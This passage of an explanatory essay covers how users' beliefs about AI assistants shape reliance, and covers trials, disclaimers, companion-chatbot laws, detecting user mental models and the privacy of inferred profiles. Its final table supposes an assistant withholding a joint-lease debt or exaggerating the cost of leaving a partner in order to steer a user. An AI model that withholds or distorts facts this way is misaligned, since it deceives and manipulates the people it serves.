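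OpenAI offers the healthcare versions to other developers, however, so patients will see a page that another company designed. If that page gives the assistant a friendly face and a first name, patients may see it as a confidant, whatever OpenAI intended. People also carry questions from one tool to another, and many regular users turn to chatbots for both practical and personal matters. A tenant using a legal tool may mention in passing that she is afraid of her partner, and she would need more than an answer about the notice period. Separate interfaces can narrow the range of beliefs a developer has to plan for, but each interface still needs the behaviours that are safe whatever the user believes.

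### Testing a default on people

Developers already test their models' replies. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a benchmark for emotional reliance, and reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Such tests can show that a reply contains a warning or encourages someone to see friends, but not whether the user then checks her lease or calls her sister, so u and r have to come from experiments with people.

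A developer can sort participants by the beliefs they already hold, or assign beliefs at random by describing the assistant differently to different people. Sorting captures real beliefs, but people who think the assistant works like a calculator may also be older or less practised, and either trait could explain their behaviour. Random assignment separates the belief from such traits, but a belief acquired from a short video may be weaker than one held for years. A good trial would use both methods and check whether the results agree.

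Rismani and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for random assignment. They recruited people who knew little about AI writing assistants (72 of 295 applicants met their strict criteria) and quizzed them after the videos to check that the two groups understood the tool differently. One flaw to avoid is that the video explaining how the tool worked lasted nearly nine minutes and the other lasted four, so length might account for some of the difference in results. Two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were also native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but a larger trial could balance the groups in advance.

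Tests should mainly measure what people do. All the participants in that experiment noticed mistakes in the tool's suggestions, and in interviews they described removing them or choosing other suggestions. None described leaving a mistake in. In the logs, however, the group given the longer explanation had accepted more flawed suggestions per word. For the lease question, a developer could give each participant a lease and ask them to write the letter to the landlord. The software would record whether they opened the lease before writing, and the date in the letter would show whether they had acted on the assistant's answer. The developer can ask about trust afterwards to help explain what participants did.

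The test should include correct answers, to measure under-reliance, and several kinds of wrong answers: a false figure with no source, an invented source, and a real link that does not support the claim. Some answers should contradict themselves, for example by giving the notice period as one month and then calculating the leaving date from two. A participant can notice the contradiction without knowing any law, so missing it suggests that she is not reading critically, and adding links would probably not help her.

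Errors in the trial should also be about as rare as they are in the real product. Rismani and colleagues planted errors in two of every five suggestions. If the real assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a trial with a 40% error rate will probably put users on their guard and make them look more careful than they are. Researchers should correct the planted errors before participants leave.

Jones and colleagues found that people learned from an adviser's record only when they were told after each answer whether it was right, so the trial should give this feedback to some participants and not to others. The group without feedback is the better guide to most everyday use. The trial should last weeks, since people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and their sense that an assistant understands them can grow over time. For personal questions, which have no answer key, researchers can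 count how often people ask for a verdict, note what they disclose, and later ask whether they discussed the problem with anyone else and whether they are content with how they decided.

Measuring each group separately takes many participants. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a warning raises the sceptics' r from 0.5 to 0.7. If each sceptic judges one right answer, the developer needs about 93 sceptics with the warning and 93 without to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that rise. If sceptics are 20% of the people who sign up, the developer must recruit about 930 participants, and twice that number to run the comparison both with and without feedback.

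Detecting rare harms requires far larger trials. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a trial would need about 3,900 conversations to have a 95% chance of including even one such case, so developers can only study these harms properly by monitoring the product after release.

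The developer should report over-reliance and under-reliance for each group under each default, because an average can hide a large effect. Suppose a trial of the warning includes 32 calculator believers, 17 search-engine believers and 51 sceptics. The warning reduces the calculator believers' losses by 25.5 each and increases the sceptics' losses by 16 each, a total of 816 in both cases. The average loss does not change, so a developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the warning had no effect, although it changed the outcome for 83 of the 100 people. The developer should also set the limit on each group's loss before the trial begins, when nobody yet knows which group would bear it. Under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, so a company that found a group at risk and released the product anyway may have to explain that decision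 to a judge.

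## Correcting what users believe

A developer can try to correct users' false beliefs instead of designing around them. A correction makes users safer only if they change their beliefs and then act differently. Most experiments measure only the change in belief, and those that measure both suggest that behaviour often changes little.

### How the product is presented

A description can change how people experience a system even if the system stays the same. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people talk to what they were told was a chatbot, but was secretly operated by a person, and introduced it with metaphors such as a toddler or an experienced butler. Metaphors that suggested high competence made people keener to try the chatbot, but people liked it more when the metaphor suggested low competence. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told 310 people that a mental health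 chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Of those told it was caring, 88% came to see it as caring, while only 44% of those told it was manipulative came to see it as manipulative. Both experiments mainly recorded what people thought of the chatbot, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone would have followed its bad advice.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested both beliefs and behaviour. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and listed uses and tips. The third presented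 them as companions and said that talking to one was like talking to a close friend who truly cared. The videos followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its mechanism, its purpose, or its beliefs and intentions.

Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Companion-video viewers gave ratings about half a point higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but almost the same ratings for bodily ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had also drawn conclusions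 about capacities it didn't mention.

The machine and tool videos had no reliable effect on these ratings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining next-word prediction will stop people from seeing a mind in an assistant. The emotional ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings could have fallen much further. Watching a video also made people more confident in their ratings, whichever view of language models it presented.

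Trust, by contrast, was highest after the tool video, averaging 4.77 out of seven, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31. People who had watched the tool video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing. A developer who switches from calling a product a companion to calling it a tool might therefore discourage users from confiding in it but encourage them to trust its figures. The higher trust is not very surprising, because none of the three scripts warned viewers that models make things up.

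### Why conduct barely changed

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult questions with two options each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. For each, they saw an answer from a fictitious system called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers so that half were wrong, half contradicted themselves, and every combination of the two occurred. One self-contradictory answer was that people could dive at Port Royal, that the government had completely banned diving there, and that licensed companies offered tours.

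The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. But people agreed with Theta about equally often in every group (76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video). The only clear difference concerned answers that contradicted themselves. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% after the machine video.

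The machine video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, which is useful if it leads them to check. But half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so someone who rejected more of them would have avoided some mistakes and missed some correct answers. Over the whole experiment, people chose the right option about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself. In the cost formula, the machine video may have both lowered u and raised r.

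Beliefs may still affect how people act. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, with about 18% higher odds for each extra point on the scale. In the first experiment, the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point. Even if higher ratings caused people to agree more, half a point would raise agreement only from 75% to about 76.5%, and an experiment of this size could easily miss such a small effect. A video that changed beliefs far more might noticeably change how people act.

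Some beliefs also matter more than others for a given task. Someone's view on whether language models have intentions has little to do with whether she should accept an answer about Port Royal, and the emotional ratings did not predict agreement. A belief about where the answer came from is more relevant. The machine video addressed this most directly, which may be why it alone affected how people treated contradictory answers. A factual quiz cannot show whether a companion video makes people disclose more or hand over personal decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that people with warmer metaphors for AI asked for more verdicts, so the video might have had a larger effect on those behaviours.

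Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the immediate effect of a single message, using low-stakes questions, and that Theta was wrong or inconsistent far more often than a real assistant would be. In ordinary life, people receive conflicting messages from advertisements, news reports and friends over many months, and nobody yet knows which ones they end up believing.

Users also form beliefs about the assistant from its replies, which can conflict with how it is described to them. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, argues that people may find it almost impossible not to treat a chatbot as human, because even babies take communication as a sign that something can act for itself. If so, whether the developer has the assistant say "I" may affect users' beliefs more than what the website calls it.

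Using an assistant can also weaken a message about it. In the second experiment, some participants rated language models before working with Theta and others afterwards. The average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before and 5.41 after among those who had watched the companion video, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after among those who had watched the tool video. Theta's contradictions were easy to see, though, and an assistant that makes its mistakes fluently would probably lower people's opinion of it less.

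### Teaching people how it works

Teaching goes further than a label or an advertisement because it tries to give users a correct model of the system. Rismani and colleagues expected people to supervise a writing assistant better if they learned how it worked. The lesson improved their understanding, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many suggestions they requested or accepted, how heavily they edited them, how many instructions they gave, or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. The letters were also about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

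People who had the lesson left more errors in their letters, but the reason is less certain. It may be that they accepted more flawed suggestions per word, but that finding comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. The difference in the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence that the lesson failed to help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

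The interviews suggest why it might not have helped. Participants said they chose suggestions that sounded like their own writing or fitted the sentence they had begun. Knowing how a language model generates text is little use for that choice and no help in spotting spelling mistakes. Rismani and colleagues add that accepting a few errors may have been a sensible way to save effort on a timed task.

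The lesson's content may also have misled people. The longer video explained that the software filtered the model's suggestions before displaying them. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have assumed that it also caught mistakes. The researchers did not test this explanation. Still, anyone writing a lesson should consider what viewers will infer from each true statement. For example, "the assistant can search the web" may lead people to think that it searched for the answer they are reading.

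Practice with feedback has better support than explanation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made people warier of an unreliable adviser. A developer could apply this in a short exercise where new users judge ten of the assistant's answers and then see which were wrong. The exercise would need to include the kinds of questions that the assistant gets wrong, because a run of correct answers could make people easier to mislead. Jones and colleagues measured behaviour soon after the feedback, so their experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

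Rismani and colleagues recommend supporting users throughout their work instead of giving them a single lesson at the start. For example, the software could highlight doubtful suggestions or attach a brief explanation to a particular one. Ongoing support would also suit a product that changes often, because a lesson about last year's assistant may no longer be true.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is the simplest correction to add, but it is also the easiest to ignore. Reinecke doubts that a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people who have come to see the assistant as human-like.

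Research on whether disclaimers work is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites some studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and reduced over-reliance, and another in which they often did not affect experienced users.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had a disclaimer at the top, some had one at the end in plain or bold type, and some had none. Trust averaged 3.94 out of five. People said bold disclaimers influenced them most, but the differences between placements were not significant.

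This evidence is weak because Todkar, a school student, collected ratings without observing what anyone did, and most of the participants were highly educated. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of five even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. The most useful finding is one participant's comment that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in it. A user who reasons this way may take the absence of a specific warning to mean that the assistant has no doubts about an answer.

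### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some governments now require companies to correct one belief. By September 2026, 12 American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Three of these laws, in New York, California and Hawaii, were already in force.

New York's rule has applied since 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. Section 1702 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires the operator of an AI companion to give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice, in speech or writing, at the beginning of any interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The enacted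 text does not require the notice to state that the companion cannot feel human emotion, although Higley (2026) reports such a requirement in *Ask the expert*.

California's law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is narrower for adults. An operator must give notice that a companion chatbot is artificial only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that they are interacting with AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours during a continuing interaction that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required regular reminders for every user. The final version does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so Skadden's *New California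 ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that cautious companies may want to notify everyone.

A general-purpose assistant may or may not fall under these laws. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the full text of New York's law, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California exempts bots that people use only for such purposes. An assistant that helps with both spreadsheets and heartbreak may therefore have a stronger claim to exemption in New York than in California, but a developer would need a lawyer's opinion. That opinion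 is worth getting because New York can seek up to $15,000 a day, and anyone injured by a violation in California can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

### The objection to reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised reminders that a chatbot is not human in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument. People who form relationships with chatbots usually know they are not talking to a human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because, not being human, it will not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder meant to weaken that attachment could therefore strengthen it.

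The two researchers also fear that reminders could distress people who already feel alone. Users may take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is not a person. The researchers warn that, in the most extreme case, a reminder might encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

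This opinion paper includes no tests of reminders on users. The evidence that users know what they are talking to is fairly direct, but the claim that a reminder would deepen attachment or cause a crisis is an inference from other research. Laestadius, interviewed in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), explains that ethical approval for experiments on people in crisis would be hard to get, and that the chatbot companies hold the data that could settle the question. She also says that a chatbot should never lie about what it is, so she is objecting to repeated, badly timed reminders.

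Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defends reminders even for people who know they are talking to an AI. He argues that they can still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment, as BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reports. The state's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting carried as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, likewise lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". According to Kokal, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association also encourages developers to include them. Another argument for reminders is that some people are mistaken. In the Searchlight survey, 6% of respondents thought that a human wrote each of an AI's answers, although some of them may have been guessing.

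### One reminder, two users

Suppose the tenant has spent three hours on a companion app describing her quarrels with her partner, and then sees a notice that she is not communicating with a human.

If she thought that the company employed counsellors to reply, she has just learned that nobody who could ring her back or send help has been listening. She may now call her sister or a helpline, which could matter a great deal if she is afraid of her partner. She may also feel foolish, and she cannot take back what she has disclosed. The notice at the start of the conversation would have served her better, if she read it.

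If she already knew she was talking to an AI, she learns nothing new from the notice, so it can help her only by interrupting her. She may see how late it is and go to bed. But it may also remind her why she is talking to an app at one in the morning. A participant in the research for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who knew without a reminder that they were talking to an AI, said "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that it felt as though they had no one else.

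A notice that the chatbot is not human is much easier to justify as a correction at the start of a conversation than later on. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 users think a person is replying, and that a notice brings each of them a benefit G and causes each of the other 95 some distress D. The opening notice does more good than harm if G is more than 19 times D. If it corrects four of the five, only one mistaken user remains after three hours, and a second notice is worthwhile only if G is more than 99 times D. Later notices therefore have to be justified as interruptions, and a suggestion to take a break might serve that purpose without mentioning that the chatbot is not human.

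Neither notice addresses many users' belief that a chatbot is slightly sentient. Laestadius observes that people can feel this even when they know it is not human. "You are not communicating with a human" does not contradict a user who thinks she has found an artificial friend who cares about her and keeps her secrets. It would be more useful to tell her that the company stores her words and that nobody will follow up on what she says.

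For children, New York has since gone beyond reminders. A law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 restricts 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). Because the law changes what the chatbot does, it could protect a child even if the child's beliefs stay the same.

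### Correction during the conversation

An assistant can also correct a false belief when the user reveals it, for example by asking the assistant to check its database. The evidence for this is indirect, but it suggests that information about a particular answer can change how people use that answer without changing their general view of language models. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to factual questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

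The assistant should therefore correct the part of the belief that affects the user's next step. The table gives some examples for the tenant. These examples have not been tested in a trial.

| False belief | What it may lead her to do | What the assistant could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| It looked up the notice period | Send the letter, or search for a source that does not exist | That it answered from memory, and that her lease settles the question |
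| It calculated the rent she owes | Pay the figure it gave | That it has not run a calculation, with an offer to run one |
| It remembers what she said in spring | Leave out that her partner is also on the lease | That it has no note of this, with a question about who signed |
| The conversation is confidential | Name her partner and describe his debts | Who keeps a record, and whether a temporary chat is available |

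Each of these corrections replaces the false belief with something the tenant can use. *The Debunking Handbook* (2020), a guide by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues to correcting misinformation, recommends this because people tend to fall back on a false explanation if they have no other. If the assistant says only that it has no database, she may assume it found the notice period somewhere else. The correction also has to be true of the product she is using, so the software around the model needs to supply the facts.

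Some false beliefs are not worth correcting. If a user asks the assistant to check its database for the year a film came out, explaining how language models work would waste her time, and frequent explanations like this would teach her to skip the corrections that matter. The assistant could search for the year and link to the page.

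## Detecting a user's mental model from a conversation

A user who asks an assistant to check its database reveals something about what she thinks it is. Most messages reveal less, so the assistant usually has to guess its user's mental model from weaker signals. A signal's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among people who hold a belief than among people who don't. A signal that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and doesn't change the odds. If 60% of users who think the assistant is a calculator phrase questions in a certain way, and 20% of other users do, the ratio is three, and seeing that phrasing triples the odds that a user holds that belief.

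### What users give away

The table lists six signals, with invented examples for the tenant. Each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example | What it suggests | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "notice period 12 month lease" | She expects a finished result | She is an expert who will judge the answer herself |
| Checking or pushing back | "Are you sure?" | She doubts the answer | She will treat a second "yes" as proof |
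| Disclosure | A page about her quarrels | She sees it as a confidant | She is giving the background that good advice needs |
| Stated belief | "You know me better than anyone" | She sees it as a confidant | She is joking |
| History | She has queried none of its last ten answers | She trusts whatever it tells her | She checked them elsewhere |
| Reply to a direct question | "I only want information" | She will decide for herself | She does not know her own habits |

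The phrasing of a user's first message may be very weak evidence of whether they think they are writing to a person or an AI. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people asked for a verdict in their opening message almost as often when they thought they were writing to another person as when they thought they were writing to an AI, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Starting from even odds, an assistant that used such a request to guess which one the user had in mind would be right about 53% of the time.

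Pushback is better evidence of a user's mental model than silence. Users do much of their checking outside the chat, so a detector that treats silence as trust will misclassify some of the most careful users as highly credulous.

Cheng and colleagues left disclosure out of their count of requests for verdicts because it is ambiguous. Stated beliefs are more useful when they concern a particular ability. For example, a tenant who writes "As I told you in spring" expects the assistant to remember, and the assistant can correct that expectation without working out what else she believes.

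A long history gives the assistant more evidence, but it can hide a change. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts, for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent account received an alert. The only four alerts came from accounts with a much longer record of such conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of any one message. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been. Still, any detector that relies on a repeated pattern will tend to miss a user's first disclosure.

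The simplest method is to ask the user. Users don't reliably report their own habits (the donors misjudged how often they asked for verdicts), so "Do you rely on me too much?" would be a poor question. "Do you want my opinion, or help weighing this up?" is better because it is about what the user wants now. However, the answer reveals little about what the user thinks the assistant is, and the question would become tiresome if repeated every day.

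### Estimating trust from past answers

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether software could infer how much someone trusted an AI adviser from their interactions with it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the adviser's answer and stated confidence, made a final choice, and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 10.

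The researchers tried four simple rules and one learned model. They tuned them on sessions from 45 participants and tested them on 900 problems from another 30. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it catches. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches half the moments of high trust and is right in half its alarms scores 0.5.

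| Method | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy over the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| Adviser's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running score of right and wrong answers | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Running score weighted by stated confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression predicting each change in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

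No method scored above 0.5 for either kind of moment. The regression tracked the general rise and fall of trust best, but it was worse than both running scores at finding moments of high trust, which are the ones that matter for over-reliance.

Such methods can miss differences between users. The running score, for example, starts at zero for everyone. After each problem, the software multiplies the old score by 1 − r, then adds r if the adviser was right or subtracts r if it was wrong, where r sets how fast old answers fade. If r is 0.2, two right answers followed by a wrong one take the score to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.088. An enthusiast and a sceptic who saw those answers would both score 0.088, although one might report a trust of nine and the other four. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that surface features of the interaction are not enough, and suggest that estimates would have to consider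 other human factors.

Estimating trust is even harder in everyday use. In the study, the software and the participants could both tell whether each answer was right, but an assistant that has just given the tenant a wrong notice period usually can't tell that it was wrong. Even a perfect estimate of trust would not reveal the user's mental model, since someone who sees the assistant as a calculator and someone who sees it as a confidant may both report nine out of ten. Estimates of trust are still useful, because participants relied on the adviser more appropriately when it adapted to the levels they had reported.

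### Guessing what the user wants

An assistant could instead guess the user's goal. Cheng and colleagues tested this on about 900 personal questions that a language model had previously answered with a verdict, an interpretation or a ready-made message. Before replying, each model had to choose whether the user wanted a fast answer, wanted to learn, or wanted to work the matter out alone ("self-discovery").

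Three closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose "fast answer" for 49% to 58% of the questions. Four small open models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, chose it for 0% to 8%. Every model read the same questions from the same people, so the gap of at least 41 percentage points must come from what each model assumes about people who ask such questions. Nobody had asked the users what they wanted, so the open models may have been just as wrong in the other direction.

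Assuming that a user wanted self-discovery led models to give fewer verdicts, and assuming that the user wanted a fast answer led them to give more. Cheng and colleagues think the closed models' assumptions may help explain why those models give verdicts more often in general. The closed models were also larger and newer, so the test cannot separate the effects of size, age and commercial training. A developer using a model as a detector should at least compare its guesses with what users report wanting, because a confident guess may reflect only the model's habits.

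### Inferring who the user is

Research on how language models represent their users mostly concerns traits such as age and gender. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on conversations with Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their best probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and social status 94% to 98% of the time, which suggested that the model forms an internal representation of the person it is talking to.

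Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that saw only the wording, not the model's activity, did about as well, with 92% to 98% accuracy. The conversations were synthetic, with language models playing users of a given age or status, so the wording revealed these traits. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's role-play and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three traits that could be compared. Garg notes that the model may still have a picture of its user, but that these scores cannot establish this.

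Traits are harder to infer for real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) had a language model guess people's traits from their conversations. For gender, the model's F1 score was 58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for a baseline that always names the most common group. For age, education and marital status, the model scored below this baseline. Probes of two models, Gemma and Llama, beat the baseline in some layers for nearly every trait, so a model's internal activity may contain more information about a user's traits than its answers do.

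Some inferences about users rely on stereotypes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines how a model fills in a user's gender on an imaginary Wikipedia page. In one example, the model fills in "Male" for a user who likes the gym and heavy weights.

Even if an assistant correctly guessed a user's age or gender, it would learn little about their mental model. In one public collection of conversations, Cheng and colleagues found that younger people asked for more verdicts, and that only age and gender predicted such requests. But in their experiment, none of the individual differences they had planned to test predicted these requests. An assistant that assumed every young user saw it as a confidant would mostly be acting on a stereotype.

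### Rare beliefs and false alarms

Suppose users treat the assistant as a confidant in 5% of conversations, and a detector flags 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 conversations, it would flag 40 of the 50 confidant conversations and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, would be correct.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. The detector's ratio is 80% divided by 10%, or eight, which is far higher than any opening message provides. But the odds start at 1 to 19, so an alarm raises them only to 8 to 19. An alarm would be more likely right than wrong only if the ratio exceeded 19.

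If the developer made the detector stricter, so that it caught 50% of confidants and wrongly flagged 2% of other users, about 57% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 25 of the 50 confidants. Checking the next message too would help less than one might hope, because a user whose chatty style caused one false alarm will probably cause another.

A detector's published accuracy can overstate how often its alarms will be right in a real product, where the group it detects may be rarer than in the test data. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges from a conversation alone whether the speaker is under 18. On 1,665 synthetic Chinese conversations, half of them from minors, it caught 90% of the minors, and 94% of its alarms were right. These figures imply false alarms for about 6%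 of adults, so if only 5% of a product's users were minors, about 43% of the alarms would be right. People also found the task hard. Fifty adults who read 40 of the conversations, a selection weighted towards difficult cases, were right 73% of the time.

Two safeguards in the age-inference system would suit a detector of mental models. The system first checks whether there is enough reason to infer age, and a single mention of school does not qualify. It must then support its judgment with words from the current conversation that are about the user, since a parent may ask about a child's homework. A detector of mental models could quote "as I told you in spring" as evidence that the user expects the assistant to remember earlier conversations, and a reviewer could check whether the inference was fair.

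### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already guesses whether a user is under 18, partly from their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it looks at general topics of conversation, times of day, patterns of use and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that someone may be under 18, it can turn on teen protections, even if the account's stated date of birth is an adult's.

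ChatGPT's age detection makes mistakes in both directions. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also put adults in teen mode. Neither article says how often this happens.

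The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found in October 2026 that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers were presumably adults, so other signals, such as when they used the accounts, may have suggested an adult user. An explicit statement of age should still count for more than time of use.

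Age is easier to detect than a mental model because it has a true value that changes slowly, and an identity document can settle a dispute about it. The tenant's view of her assistant may change within a day, and no document could prove that she does not see it as a confidant.

### What a profile costs in privacy

An adult wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT may have to give up some privacy to leave it, by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI states that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. Users who object to age prediction can avoid it by verifying their age, if their account allows that, or can write to OpenAI. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that when OpenAI announced the system, it called the checks "a privacy compromise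 for adults" but a worthwhile one.

A profile of someone's beliefs about the assistant could be more sensitive than their age. To find users who treat the assistant as a confidant, the software has to analyse the messages they most expect to stay private, and the label it produces is also private information. A label such as "accepts whatever it is told" would be valuable to a fraudster or an advertiser. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that companies could use estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant makes such estimates.

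Users may also have no way of knowing what the software has inferred. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of how language models infer demographic traits from questions alone, warns that other systems may store these guesses in profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. Asking the assistant may not help. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), some models asked about a user's traits replied that they had no access to personal data unless the user had shared it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data may count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, so a stored label such as "emotionally dependent" could fall under the strict rules for health data.

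Letting users delete the assistant's notes about them solves much of this, but it can conflict with protecting them. One tester, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then told ChatGPT to forget it because "I was joking lol". ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. The Youth AI Safety Institute counted this as a breach of OpenAI's own rules for minors, but an adult who asked ChatGPT to forget a quarrel with her partner could rightly expect it to comply.

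Developers can avoid many of the drawbacks by having the assistant draw conclusions about a message instead of a person. If the tenant assumes that the assistant has a note of what she said in spring, it can correct her based on that sentence alone and discard the inference when the conversation ends. A label such as "confidant" would carry over to her next question about the rent.

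## Whether the assistant should adapt to what it detects

An assistant that corrects the tenant's "as I told you in spring" is adapting to one sentence. A developer could go further and have the assistant adapt its answers to what each user seems to believe about it. The assistant could match those beliefs by behaving as the user expects, or compensate for the mistakes they lead her to make. In either case, it could vary its presentation (tone, length and layout), the scope of its help (for example, whether it gives a verdict or only sets out options) or its factual content.

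### One question answered two ways

Suppose the tenant sees the assistant as a confidant and asks, "Should I leave him?"

| What varies | Matching | Compensating |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The warm, familiar voice of a friend | A plainer voice, with a reminder that it has heard only her side |
| Scope of help | A verdict: "You should leave him" | Her options, where each might lead, and a question about whom else she has talked to |
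| Factual content | Leaves out that she may still owe rent under a joint lease, because the news would upset her | Exaggerates the cost of leaving, so that she does not act on its word alone |

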